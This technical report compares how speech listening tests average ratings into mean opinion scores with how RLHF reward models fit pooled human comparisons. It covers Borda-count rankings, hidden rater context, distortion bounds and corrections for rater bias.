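# What averaging human ratings discards when preference labels train reward models

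## How listening tests and reward models turn ratings into one number

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of the models' output. People read two responses to the same prompt and say which is better. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those judgements so that it assigns a single number to any response. They then train the language model to produce responses with high numbers. Because many people supply the judgements but the reward model gives each response only one number, fitting it combines their judgements into a kind of average.

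Speech engineers have been averaging judgements for much longer than people have been training reward models. To measure how good a telephone connection or a synthetic voice sounds, they play clips to a panel and take the mean of the listeners' scores. They have learned that the mean hides differences in how listeners use the scale, shifts caused by the other clips in the test, listener fatigue, and real differences in taste. These problems may not all carry over to reward models, because RLHF mostly asks people to compare outputs rather than score them. A problem with scores may cancel out in a comparison or persist in another form.

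The two fields have different words for the same things, so this report uses one set of terms for both. A rater is anyone who scores or compares items, whether a listener or an annotator of model output. An item is the speech clip or response to a prompt being judged. A rating is a score for one item, and a comparison is a judgement of which of two items is better. A preference label is the recorded result of a comparison, or of two ratings converted into a comparison.

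### From clips to a mean opinion score

The standard procedure comes from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. Its *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1996), which engineers call P.800, is still in force. In the simplest P.800 test, absolute category rating, a rater hears one short clip of speech and rates it bad, poor, fair, good or excellent. These ratings count as 1 to 5. *ITU-T P.800 methods*, a product sheet from the Danish test laboratory FORCE Technology, describes a test in which 32 untrained listeners judge one sound file at a time. They answer the same question throughout, which may be about speech quality, listening effort or loudness.

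The mean opinion score (MOS) of an item is the sum of its ratings divided by the number of raters. *Formal Definition of QoE Metrics* (Hoßfeld, Heegaard and colleagues, 2016) treats it as an estimate of an expected value, the mean rating that the whole population of raters would give. (QoE is "quality of experience", the field's name for quality as users perceive it.) Engineers take the mean even though doing so treats the five categories as equally spaced. Strictly, the categories only have an order, and raters may well hear a wider gap between fair and good than between good and excellent.

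Many panels now work over the web. *P.808 Multilingual Speech Enhancement Testing* (2025) describes tests under P.808, ITU's version of the procedure for crowdsourcing. To qualify, paid workers answer questions about their hearing and transcribe speech in noise. They hear training clips covering the test's whole range of quality, repeat the training at fixed intervals, and encounter check clips among the real ones. Each clip needs at least eight ratings, so when the experimenters reject a worker's rating, the clip returns to the pool.

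A MOS of 3.8 means little by itself. ITU's *Mean opinion score interpretation and reporting* (P.800.2, 2016) has one clause on the statistical analysis of the scores and another on how to report them. ITU tells experimenters to report the context in which they collected the ratings along with the value. It regards values from separate experiments as comparable only if the experiments were designed for comparison, and even then only after a statistical check. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025), a guide for speech synthesis researchers, has a more practical list: how many listeners took part, what question they answered, and the scale's range and increments.

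Researchers often leave out details of their listening tests. *Why We Should Report the Details in Subjective Evaluation of TTS* (2023) surveyed 80 speech synthesis papers from Interspeech 2022 that used mean opinion scores (MOS). About a third did not give the number of raters, and 51 gave none of the instructions. *Stuck in the MOS pit* (Kirkland, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) surveyed papers from 2021 and 2022 and found that many did not make clear whether listeners had judged naturalness or overall quality. Readers of such papers get a score to one or two decimal places without knowing which of the two it measures.

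*Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (ITU, 2015) defines another design, MUSHRA, in which a rater scores several processed versions of the same passage together. The set includes a hidden copy of the unprocessed original and at least two hidden anchors, which are deliberately degraded versions of known quality. In comparison category rating, which ITU added to P.800 in an annex in 1996, the rater hears a pair of clips and grades one against the other on a seven-point scale. This grade is similar to a preference label.

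### From comparisons to a reward

To collect preference labels, developers have one or more language models answer a prompt, then show a rater two of the answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on many models. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and advised the user to check a recent source. The user preferred the second answer, and that choice is the label. Developers collect data in this form mainly because comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one.

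The reward model is usually a language model itself. Developers take a pretrained one, remove the final layer, which predicts the next word, and put in its place a layer with a single output. Write r(x, A) for the number that it assigns to response A to prompt x. To connect these numbers with the labels, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Under this model the chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

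P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

With equal scores the chance is 50%. A gap of 1 makes it 73%, and a gap of 2 makes it 88%. Training then adjusts the reward model so as to minimise the average over all n labels of

−log σ(r(x, preferred response) − r(x, rejected response))

which is the same as making the observed labels as probable as possible. If the model already puts the preferred response 2 points ahead, that label contributes a loss of 0.13 and hardly changes anything. If the model has the rejected response 2 points ahead, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the two scores towards each other.

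The formula uses only the differences between scores. Liu and colleagues point out that adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt would leave the fit exactly as good. A reward of 3 therefore has no meaning on its own, whereas a listener's rating of 3 originally meant "fair".

Next comes the training of the language model itself. Developers look for the model whose responses have the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the model they started with:

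average reward − τ × (divergence from the starting model)

The divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the language model may learn to produce odd responses that score highly only because of errors in the reward model. Proximal policy optimisation, a common algorithm for this training, raises the probability of high-reward responses in steps that are kept small.

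This objective has an exact solution. In the ideally trained model, the odds of producing A rather than B equal the odds in the starting model multiplied by e^((r(x, A) − r(x, B))/τ). If seven raters in ten prefer A to B and nothing else constrains the two scores, the loss is lowest when the gap between them is log(7/3), or about 0.85. If the starting model was equally likely to produce either response, then with τ = 1 the trained model produces A seven times for every three times it produces B, which matches the raters' split. With τ = 0.1, the odds are (7/3)^10, or about 4,800 to 1. Real training stops short of the exact solution, but a weak penalty still tends to turn a moderate majority among raters into near-unanimity in the output.

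Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) substitutes the exact solution of the reinforcement learning objective into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the language model on the labels in a single stage. DPO still assumes a single underlying score, so it treats disagreement between raters the same way as fitting a reward model does, though less visibly.

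The role of human labels in training language models in 2026 is hard to quantify. They are used alongside AI feedback, where a language model compares the responses, and automatically checkable rewards, where a program tests whether, say, a mathematical answer is right. For tasks without such a check, *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes two dominant forms of supervision, preference judgements and rubrics (lists of criteria for grading a response). It cites work in which training on rubrics did better than preference-trained reward models at following instructions. Public benchmarks for reward models also draw their labels from different sources. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that JudgeBench's labels come from verifiable correctness alone, while RewardBench V2's come from a mix of a language model judge, verification and people. Human comparisons are still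 a standard source of labels, though far from the only one, and the arithmetic of averaging them is the same whatever their share.

### Three ways to average

"Averaging" refers to three operations in this field, and they can give different results for the same raters. Suppose ten people compare two responses, A and B. Seven find A slightly better and would rate A 4 and B 3. The other three strongly object to A and would rate A 1 and B 5.

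Averaging the ratings for each item gives 3.1 for A and 3.6 for B, so B wins because three people feel strongly. A mean opinion score (MOS) is this kind of average. A public example for speech is BVCC, which *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (2023) describes as a large set of MOS ratings for clips from 187 systems, including natural speech. The mean partly reflects how much people mind. Whether it should is debatable, since a rater who simply likes the ends of the scale influences it as much as one with a serious complaint.

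A majority vote requires several labels for the same pair. Here A wins by seven to three, and the dataset records "A". If the developers store only that label, it is identical to one from a ten-to-nil vote, and the reward model cannot recover the difference from this pair. The loss for the pair keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens in favour of A, so it sets no limit on that gap. In practice, other pairs and early stopping limit it.

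Pooling is the least conspicuous of the three because nobody computes an average explicitly; the averaging happens when the reward model is fitted. Each pair goes to one rater, different raters label different pairs, and the developers fit a single reward function to all the labels without recording who gave which. Suppose ten pairs resemble A and B closely enough for the reward model to treat them alike, and each of our ten raters labels one. Seven labels then favour the A-like response and three the B-like one. The fit settles on the gap of 0.85, so A wins again, this time by a margin that reflects the split. PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations), a public benchmark for reward models, contains labels of this kind. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* gives the source of PPE's human labels as "single human".

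Pooling keeps the proportion of votes, which a majority vote discards, but loses who cast them. The Bradley-Terry formula includes a prompt and two responses but no rater, so, as Liu and colleagues note, it assumes one preference mechanism common to all annotators. A gap of 0.85 fits both a population in which everybody picks A seven times in ten and one in which 70% always pick A and 30% never do. The rater's identity is an example of hidden context, meaning anything that affects a label but does not reach the reward model. For PRISM in particular, Liu and colleagues consider the variation between users a scientific signal and not a nuisance, but the standard formula cannot represent it. With more than two responses, what the pooled score measures is related to the Borda count, an item's average chance of being preferred to the others.

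### What goes into a single rating

To say what an average discards, one needs an account of what was in the ratings to begin with. A simple one has five parts:

rating = item quality + rater offset + this rater's preference for this item + effect of the test context + noise of the occasion

Suppose a clip of synthetic speech has a quality of 3.4. The rater scores everything half a point high, but she dislikes nasal voices like this one, which lowers her score by 0.8. The clip follows several bad ones, which raises her score by 0.3, and a door slams halfway through, which lowers it by 0.4. The total is 3.0, so she picks "fair". Another rater may also pick "fair" through a different combination of adjustments.

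To give the sum a definite meaning, we define item quality as the average rating over a whole population of raters in a neutral context. Offsets and preferences then average out to zero across that population, though not necessarily across a panel. The sum is also a simplification, because it leaves out how widely each rater spreads their scores. Some raters use the whole scale, while others stay between 3 and 4. Describing this difference requires multiplying the quality differences by a factor for each rater, called the rater slope.

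Averaging over a panel affects each part differently. It is meant to reduce the noise, which shrinks as the panel grows, provided it is independent from rater to rater. The offsets become the panel's average offset, which doesn't affect a ranking if the same people rate every item. The effect of context doesn't shrink at all if everybody hears the same clips in the same test, because every rating then contains it. Individual preferences become the average preference of the people on the panel. The ITU acknowledges this for MUSHRA, saying that in principle the result holds only for the listeners who took part, and that a larger panel allows a claim about listeners more generally.

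Separating the parts of a rating requires data that a simple test doesn't collect. To estimate a rater's offset, the experimenter needs many ratings from that person. To measure the effect of context, the experimenter needs ratings of the same item alongside different items. *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* collected these by having new listeners rate the BVCC systems again in smaller and smaller sets, keeping only the better half each time. Distinguishing a preference from noise requires the same person to judge the same item twice. MUSHRA provides for such repeats, and the ITU defines a rater's reliability by how close the repeated ratings are. A preference dataset with one label per pair has no repeats, so it can't show whether a given label reflects the rater's taste or a mistake.

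An item that every rater gives a 3 has a MOS of 3, and so does an item that half the raters give a 1 and the other half a 5. If we set offsets, context and noise to zero, the second item's preference term is −2 for half the panel and +2 for the other half, and these cancel in the mean. The standard deviation of the ratings is 0 for the first item and 2 for the second, the smallest and largest values possible at that mean. Hoßfeld and colleagues give the largest possible standard deviation on a scale from 1 to 5 as √(−u² + 6u − 5), where u is the mean. It is 2 at a mean of 3 but only 1.3 at a mean of 4.5, so averaging can hide the most disagreement when the mean is near the middle of the scale.

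A larger panel makes the mean more precise, but the second item's mean is still 3.0, a score that no rater gave. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the mean, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of raters. For this item, it falls from about 0.45 with 20 raters to 0.04 with 2,000.

Telephone companies wanted to know how many callers were unhappy, and for a long time they estimated this from the mean rating. The E-model, a formula for planning telephone networks, assumes that opinions follow a bell curve. From a MOS of 3.0, it estimates that 45% of users find the quality good or better and 21% find it poor or worse. The true figures are 0% and 0% for our first item, and 50% and 50% for our second.

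Preference labels don't distinguish the two items in this pair either. Raters who gave the second item a 5 choose it over the first, those who gave it a 1 choose the first, and the fitted gap is log(50/50), or zero, the same as for two identical responses. Keeping all the ratings, and not only their mean, shows that the second item got 1s and 5s, but not why. If the people who gave it a 5 would do so again next week, the item divides its audience. If half of them would switch to a 1, and as many of the others to a 5, people find the item hard to judge. The first week's ratings would look the same in both cases.

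## What fitting one reward to pooled comparisons computes

Suppose that 80% of raters value response A at 1 and response B at 0, and that the other 20% value A at 0 and B at 10. The mean is 0.8 for A and 2.0 for B, so averaging honest ratings puts B first. If each rater instead only picks the response they value more, A gets 80% of the labels, and the Bradley-Terry fit reverses the ranking, putting A ahead by log(0.8/0.2) = log 4, or about 1.39.

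Raising the 10 to 1,000 would increase B's mean to 200 without changing any labels. If the later training only weakly penalizes moving away from the starting model, A's lead can result in a model that produces A almost every time.

### Hidden context

To analyse cases like this one, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, write the value of an item as u(a, z). Here a is the item and z is the hidden context. In the example above, z is the group that the rater belongs to. It can also be momentary noise in a rater's judgement, a fact that the rater knows and the reward model doesn't, or the instructions that the rater was following. However many labels the developers collect, all they learn about two items a and b is

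p(a, b) = the share of cases in which u(a, z) is greater than u(b, z), counting ties as half

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary chatbot that helps American school students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is for low-income students, so training on their labels makes the chatbot leave it out. The omission saves most users a little reading, but a poorer student may never learn how to pay for college.

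They also ran an experiment on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which raters judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They trained a reward model on the combined labels without indicating which standard applied to each pair. They then measured how often it scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The combined model did so for 25.1% of the prompts, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on harmlessness labels and 52.4% for one trained only on helpfulness labels. It was nearly as accurate as the helpfulness model at predicting which answer people found more helpful (68.2% against 72.6%).

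The researchers had to create some of this hidden context themselves. Most prompts in the harmlessness half of the original dataset were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so a reward model could learn to infer from the prompt which standard applied. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the pairs by the opposite standard. The experiment therefore measures what pooling does when nothing in the prompt reveals the context. Differences between annotators are usually hidden in this way, since a prompt carries no information about who will judge the answers.

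### Why the fitted reward ranks items by Borda count

With two items, the fitted gap is the log of the odds. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with three items, in which five people rank three colours. Two prefer red to green and green to blue. The other three prefer blue to red and red to green. If each person compares every pair, red wins 7 comparisons, blue wins 6 and green wins 2. Each colour takes part in ten comparisons, so the Borda counts are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. Red comes first, although three of the five people like blue best.

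Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward fitted to pooled comparisons puts items in exactly this order. The argument is short. When the loss is at its minimum, a tiny change in any one score makes no difference to it. For the score of item a, this condition works out as

sum of σ(r(a) − r(c)) over all other items c = sum of p(a, c) over all other items c

The left side is the number of wins that the fitted scores predict for a, and the right side is the number it actually gets. The fit matches every item's total, though it may be wrong about particular pairs. If one item has a higher score than another, it has a better predicted chance against every opponent they share and a better than even predicted chance against the other item, so its predicted total is higher. Its actual total is therefore higher too, since predicted and actual totals are equal.

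For the colours, the fitted scores are 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. They predict that red beats blue 58% of the time and green 82% of the time, but red actually beats blue 40% of the time and always beats green. The two errors cancel, because red's predicted win rates (0.58 + 0.82) and actual win rates (0.40 + 1.00) both add up to 1.40. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

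The theorem assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a separate score for each item that can take any value. If some responses appear more often than others, a modified result holds, in which the count gives more weight to the more frequent opponents. The choice of opponents can decide the winner. Nobody likes green best, but removing it makes blue beat red by three votes to two. Adding three more shades of blue that nobody can tell from the first also puts blue ahead of red, by 0.54 to 0.52. Language models often produce many rewordings of one answer, so the number of rewordings in the data can shift the rewards. Halpern and colleagues describe a corrected loss that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but developers then have to decide what counts as close.

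The assumption of free scores is the least realistic, since a real reward model computes all its scores from one set of parameters. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Halpern and colleagues, 2024) presents a theorem about rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features. It constructs a case in which every rater prefers one response to another, yet the fitted reward ranks them the other way round. The same weights have to fit all the comparisons, so minimizing the loss can mean misranking the unanimous pair to fit others better. This can't happen with free scores. The theorem proves that such cases exist, but it doesn't estimate how often they arise in large reward models.

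Developers can get a different rule from the same votes by reducing the votes on each pair to a single majority label before fitting. The reward then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks items by how many others they beat in a majority vote. For the colours, that puts blue first, so storing one label per pair instead of all five changes the winner. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) treat the choice of loss function as the choice of a voting rule and design losses for other rules. However, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count is the only rule awarding points by rank that developers can compute from pooled proportions. Counting first choices, for example, requires each rater's whole ranking.

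*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues (2025) that RLHF respects pairwise majorities when a single evaluator labels each comparison. The recorded majority for each pair is then just that evaluator's preference. If the evaluator holds an unusual view, the reward can agree with every recorded label and still disagree with most raters.

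### Percentiles instead of strengths

A second way of writing the Borda count makes the contrast with the mean clearer. For each rater, find the share of the other items that this rater values less than item a. This is the item's percentile for that rater. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count is the average of these percentiles:

mean value of a = average over z of u(a, z)

Borda count of a = average over z of F_z(u(a, z))

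F_z converts a value into its percentile for rater or context z. Two people rank red at the top and three rank it in the middle, so its average percentile is (2 × 100% + 3 × 50%) / 5 = 70%, the same 0.7 as before.

An item's percentile can't exceed 100%, however strongly a rater feels about it, and equal gains in value raise the percentile less as it nears that limit. If a rater's values for the items follow a bell curve, raising an item from average to one standard deviation above average moves it from the 50th percentile to the 84th. Raising one from two standard deviations above average to three moves it only from about the 98th to just short of the 100th. The rater gains the same amount in both cases, but the Borda count gives the first gain roughly 16 times the weight of the second.

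Siththaranjan and colleagues checked this in a simulation with items numbered from 0 to 1. Every rater valued items below 0.8 at their number. Half the raters valued items from 0.8 up at twice their number and the other half valued them at zero, so the mean value of every item was still its number. Ranking by mean value would therefore put item 0.9 above item 0.79. Averaging each item's percentile across raters gives a Borda count of 0.5 for item 0.9 and 0.89 for item 0.79. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda counts, so item 0.9 ended up below item 0.79.

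### When the ranking agrees with the mean

Pooling does recover the ranking by mean value in one important case, when all items are equally noisy. An item's noise here is the difference between its value in a given context and its mean value. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the noise is independent across items and has the same distribution for every item, the fitted reward ranks items by their means. (They add a mild technical condition, which normal and uniform noise both satisfy.) The item with the higher mean is then more likely to beat any given opponent, so it also has the higher Borda count.

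This describes raters well if they want the same thing and sometimes make mistakes, because a rater is about as likely to misread a line in one response as in another. But when raters want different things, it describes them poorly, because some responses divide people more than others. In the 80/20 example, A's value is never more than 0.8 from its mean, while B's is 2 below its mean for most raters and 8 above it for the rest.

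It might seem enough for the majority on each pair to prefer the item with the higher mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it isn't, with three items that I will call X, Y and Z:

| Share of raters | Value of X | Value of Y | Value of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Mean | 6.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |

X beats Y and Z with 60% of the votes each, and Y beats Z with 90%. In each pair, the majority prefers the option with the higher mean value. But the Borda count is 0.60 for X and 0.65 for Y, because Y's large win over Z makes up for its loss to X. The fitted reward also ranks Y first, even though Y's mean value is less than half of X's.

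No algorithm can always determine from the labels alone which response has the higher mean value. Let A be worth 0 to everyone. In one population, B is worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the other half, for a mean of 1. In another, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, for a mean of −1. Both populations split 50/50 between A and B, so any method that uses only the labels must rank the two responses the same way in both, and it will be wrong in at least one. Halpern and colleagues note that this problem remains when choices are noisy, unless the probability of choosing a response rises linearly with its advantage, which it doesn't in the Bradley-Terry model.

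The lack of information about strength of preference matters even when everyone agrees. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two improvements to a model's answers: correcting an obvious spelling mistake and removing dangerous medical advice. People would choose the improved answer nearly every time in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model assigns both improvements about the same increase in reward. When training has to give up a little on one prompt to gain on another, the labels don't show which matters more. Whitfill and Slocum asked labelers how much they would pay for each improvement and trained a model on the amounts. On new pairs, its squared error in predicting these amounts was 56% lower than that of a model trained on plain choices. The comparison favours the model trained on amounts, but it does suggest that choice frequencies are a poor substitute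 for strength of preference.

### Should strong preferences count for more?

The 80/20 example shows why a reward model should count how strongly people prefer an option. If everyone gets A, each member of the minority loses ten times what each member of the majority gains. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, also cite a formal argument, a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. If a society's preferences satisfy the usual axioms for choice under risk, and the society is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, then its preferences must follow a weighted sum of individual values. Borda count isn't such a sum. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't supply the weights, though, so somebody still has to decide whether one person's 10 means as much as another's.

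In practice, raters would have to report the 10 themselves. With ten raters in the same proportions, the ratings for A add up to 8 and those for B to 20. If one supporter of A writes down 20 instead of 1, A's total rises to 27 and A wins. That rater may be lying, or may just use larger numbers than the others do. A comparison prevents this because each rater can only pick a side. Wojtowicz and colleagues use the same idea to build voting rules under which nobody gains by misreporting. Their rules reduce each person's preferences to a vote for one side or the other on each question. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, even if those people are sincere.

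Pooled comparisons are open to a different kind of manipulation. If two of blue's three supporters in the five-person colour example falsely claim to prefer green to red, red loses two wins and drops to 5, while blue stays at 6 and comes first. These supporters report their preferences about blue truthfully but rank its strongest rival lower than they really would, an old tactic under Borda count. The tactic requires at least three items, so people have a reason to lie when a reward is fitted across many pairs but not when they vote on a single pair.

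Keeping each rater's labels separate doesn't solve this either. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues studied a method that estimates a reward for each rater and then maximises a cautious estimate of their average. They constructed a case in which one rater ruins the result for everyone else by overstating a preference about something none of them cares about. They also proved that any method that fully removes the incentive to misreport can, in the worst case, achieve at most 1/k of the best possible average value, where k is the number of raters. Paid annotators may have little incentive to misreport, while users with a stake in what a chatbot says about them have more.

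I think the case for counting intensity is stronger when developers have independent evidence of what is at stake, as with the Pell Grant, than when they have only the raters' own numbers. With comparisons, developers don't have to trust those numbers, but a mild inconvenience and a serious loss count the same.

### How much value pooling can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) puts bounds on this loss in average value. It defines a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the method achieves. In the 80/20 example, always giving A has a ratio of 2.0/0.8 = 2.5. The paper limits values to between 0 and 1 and assumes that each rater follows a personal Bradley-Terry model, choosing a over b with probability σ(β(u(a) − u(b))). A large β means that raters almost always choose what they value more.

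Noise of this kind helps because people choose less consistently when they care less. If we divide the values in the 80/20 example by 10 to fit the range and set β to 5, the majority, for whom A is worth only 0.1 more than B, choose A 62% of the time. The minority choose B 99% of the time. A then gets 49.9% of all votes, so the fitted reward no longer scores A far above B. But it scores them almost equally, even though B is worth 2.5 times as much on average.

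Gölz and colleagues build their main proof on a population much like this one. They hide one response like B among many like A, with the groups balanced so that every pair splits exactly evenly. No method can then find the valuable response, even with unlimited labels, if each rater contributes one comparison. The resulting floor on distortion is

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is 1.08 for β = 1, 2.53 for β = 5 and 5.0 for β = 10. The floor rises with β because a rater who never wavers gives no clue to how strongly they feel. For a reward fitted to pooled comparisons and then maximised without any penalty, the distortion is at most the square of this number, or 6.4 for β = 5. For large β it is at least about β itself, twice the floor.

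If raters give several labels each, both bounds still hold for pooled rewards, but a method that tracks which labels came from the same rater might beat the floor. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater can be enough to work out which types of rater make up the population, given some assumptions about how their preferences are structured. Developers could then distinguish a response worth 2 to everyone from one worth 3 to half and 1 to the rest, which they can't do with one comparison per rater. They could also maximise something other than the mean, such as a measure that prefers the first response.

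The penalty for moving away from the starting model makes the worst case much worse. If nearly all the labels compare one of two responses with a third that the starting model hardly ever produces, the scores of the first two depend mostly on how they do against the third. A response that a tiny minority loves may then score slightly higher than one with far more value to most people. If the penalty keeps the trained model from producing the third response, the model will favor the one the minority loves. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion can then grow exponentially with β. If developers choose which responses to pair in a correlated way, the distortion has no limit for a given β. The same concern applies to public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which rank language models with a pooled Bradley-Terry fit and show users some pairs of models more often than others.

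Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative that drops the single score, reaches the floor with or without the penalty. Developers train the language model so that no permitted rival would win more than half of the comparisons against it, and the result may be a mixture of several responses. This method also handles cycles, in which one majority prefers X to Y, another prefers Y to Z, and a third prefers Z to X. Such cycles can arise even when each rater is consistent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) notes that no reward model can represent them, because numbers always have an order.

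Worst cases are a poor guide to ordinary losses, and there is little direct evidence on how large ordinary losses are. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person for training and held out other ratings to measure the value people got. Nash learning served everyone the same mixture. On average, the best fixed mixture for the worst-off group would have been worth 28% more to that group than the one it was served, a ratio of 1.28. An algorithm that took account of which groups each person belonged to reduced the ratio to 1.08.

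## Raters who use the scale differently

Suppose two speech clips have true qualities of 3.2 and 3.0. A harsh rater, who scores everything half a point too low, rates only the first clip. A lenient rater, who scores everything half a point too high, rates only the second. The clips get 2.7 and 3.5, so the worse clip scores 0.8 points higher. If both raters score both clips, the harsh rater gives 2.7 and 2.5 and the lenient rater gives 3.7 and 3.5, so the means are 3.2 and 3.0 and the clips are in the right order.

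The two raters agree about which clip is better and differ only in rater offset. This offset distorts the ranking of items only when different people rate different items. In a laboratory test, everybody usually rates everything, but crowdsourced tests and preference datasets spread their items over hundreds or thousands of people, and any two of them may have rated few of the same items.

### Estimating offsets and inconsistency

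Engineers who test video quality face the same problem. Li, Bampis and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments*, describe each rater by two numbers, an offset and an inconsistency:

rating = ψ + Δ + v × X

Here ψ is the item's true quality, Δ is the rater's offset, v is the rater's inconsistency, and X is a random draw from a standard bell curve. The harsh rater above has a Δ of −0.5. A rater who clicks at random has a large v.

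Nobody knows the true qualities, so the method estimates items and raters in turn. It starts with each item's plain mean. A rater's offset is then the average difference between that rater's ratings and those means. Subtracting both the item's mean and the rater's offset from each rating leaves a residual, and the standard deviation of a rater's residuals is the first estimate of v. The next step updates the qualities and offsets:

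quality of an item = weighted mean of (rating − rater offset), with weights 1/v²

offset of a rater = mean of (rating − item quality)

The calculation repeats with the new values until the qualities stop changing. The weights make a rater with a v of 0.5 count four times as much as one with a v of 1.

The ITU's correction for video tests, in recommendation P.913, is roughly the first pass of this procedure without the weights. An older ITU rule, BT.500, discards every rating from anyone whose scores are too often far from everyone else's. Li and colleagues tried BT.500 on a Netflix dataset in which a software fault had shuffled four people's scores, and it rejected three of the four. The new model estimated a very high inconsistency for all four, so their ratings counted for very little, but it excluded nobody.

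On 22 public datasets, the model fitted the ratings better than the plain mean, BT.500 or P.913, on a measure that rewards close fit and penalises extra parameters. For well-run laboratory tests, the choice of method made little difference to the final scores. It mattered more in a crowdsourced test of 1,859 video clips with about 290 ratings each. When Li and colleagues compared estimates of the clips' quality from a random tenth of the ratings with estimates from all of them, their model gave the closest match. This shows that the estimates are stable, but there were no true scores to test their accuracy against.

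*Recover Subjective Quality Scores from Noisy Measurements* (Li and Bampis, 2016) proposed an earlier version of the model that also estimates how hard each scene is to judge. Rippling water in the dark, for instance, is harder to rate than a bright blue sky. The later model leaves out scene difficulty to make the estimates more stable, so it underestimates the consistency of a careful rater who happened to get the difficult scenes.

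Neither version includes a rater slope, so differences in slope also end up in v. Suppose the items' qualities have a standard deviation of 1, and one rater spreads the scores only half as widely as the others. Even if this rater is perfectly consistent, the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.5. The model also counts steady but unusual tastes as inconsistency, so a viewer who always minds blur more than the rest of the panel gets less weight.

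### A simpler correction for speech

Akrami and Gamper (2022), in *Speech MOS Multi-Task Learning and Rater Bias Correction*, use a correction that needs no repeated estimation. They calculate a rater's offset as the average difference between the rater's score for each clip and the mean of the other raters' scores for that clip, then subtract it from all of the rater's scores. Leaving the rater out of the mean is important with small panels. With five ratings per clip, including the rater's score would move the mean a fifth of the way towards it and shrink the measured offset by about a fifth.

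A second version also corrects for slope. It fits a straight line for each rater,

corrected rating = a × rating + b

and chooses a and b to bring the corrected ratings as close as possible to the other raters' means. Akrami and Gamper tested both versions on 29,294 clips with at least ten ratings each, from 3,363 raters. For each rating, they used four other people's scores to estimate the correction and at least five more to check it. Both versions brought most raters closer to the scores of the people held out for checking.

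They then looked at a neural network that predicts a MOS from audio. Correcting the offsets in its training labels reduced its error only from 0.611 to 0.608, but they knew who the raters were for just 8,190 of the training clips. Correcting the ratings used to test a related network reduced its error more, from 0.586 to 0.535 with the offset correction and to 0.392 with the straight lines.

The drop to 0.392 probably overstates the improvement. When ratings are noisy, the best-fitting line usually has a slope below 1, which pulls the ratings towards the middle of the scale and leaves a narrower range of scores to predict. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was about 80% with either correction, compared with 77% before. Akrami and Gamper call these results preliminary and say they would need more ratings per clip to tell whether the correction had reduced the noise in the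 labels.

### What no correction can recover

Adding half a point to every item's quality and subtracting half a point from every rater's offset leaves the ratings unchanged, so the data give no reason to prefer one version over the other. Li and colleagues resolve this by requiring the offsets to average zero. They argue that bias is relative, so a whole panel cannot be lenient.

The requirement assumes that the panel is typical of the people whose opinion matters. If the panel consists entirely of sound engineers who score a point lower than ordinary listeners would, the corrected scores will still be a point too low. That doesn't affect the order of items within the test, but it affects comparisons with another panel. A shared preference is worse because it also changes the order. If every rater favours long answers, for example, the correction treats length as part of an answer's quality.

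Even relative offsets can't be estimated unless raters share items, directly or through other raters. In the opening example, where each clip had one rater, let the offsets be −d and +d. The qualities are then 2.7 + d and 3.5 − d. Every value of d fits the two ratings perfectly, but 0.5 gives the true qualities and 0 puts the worse clip ahead. If there were no noise, a single clip rated by both people would determine d. Their ratings of it would differ by 1.0, so d would be 0.5.

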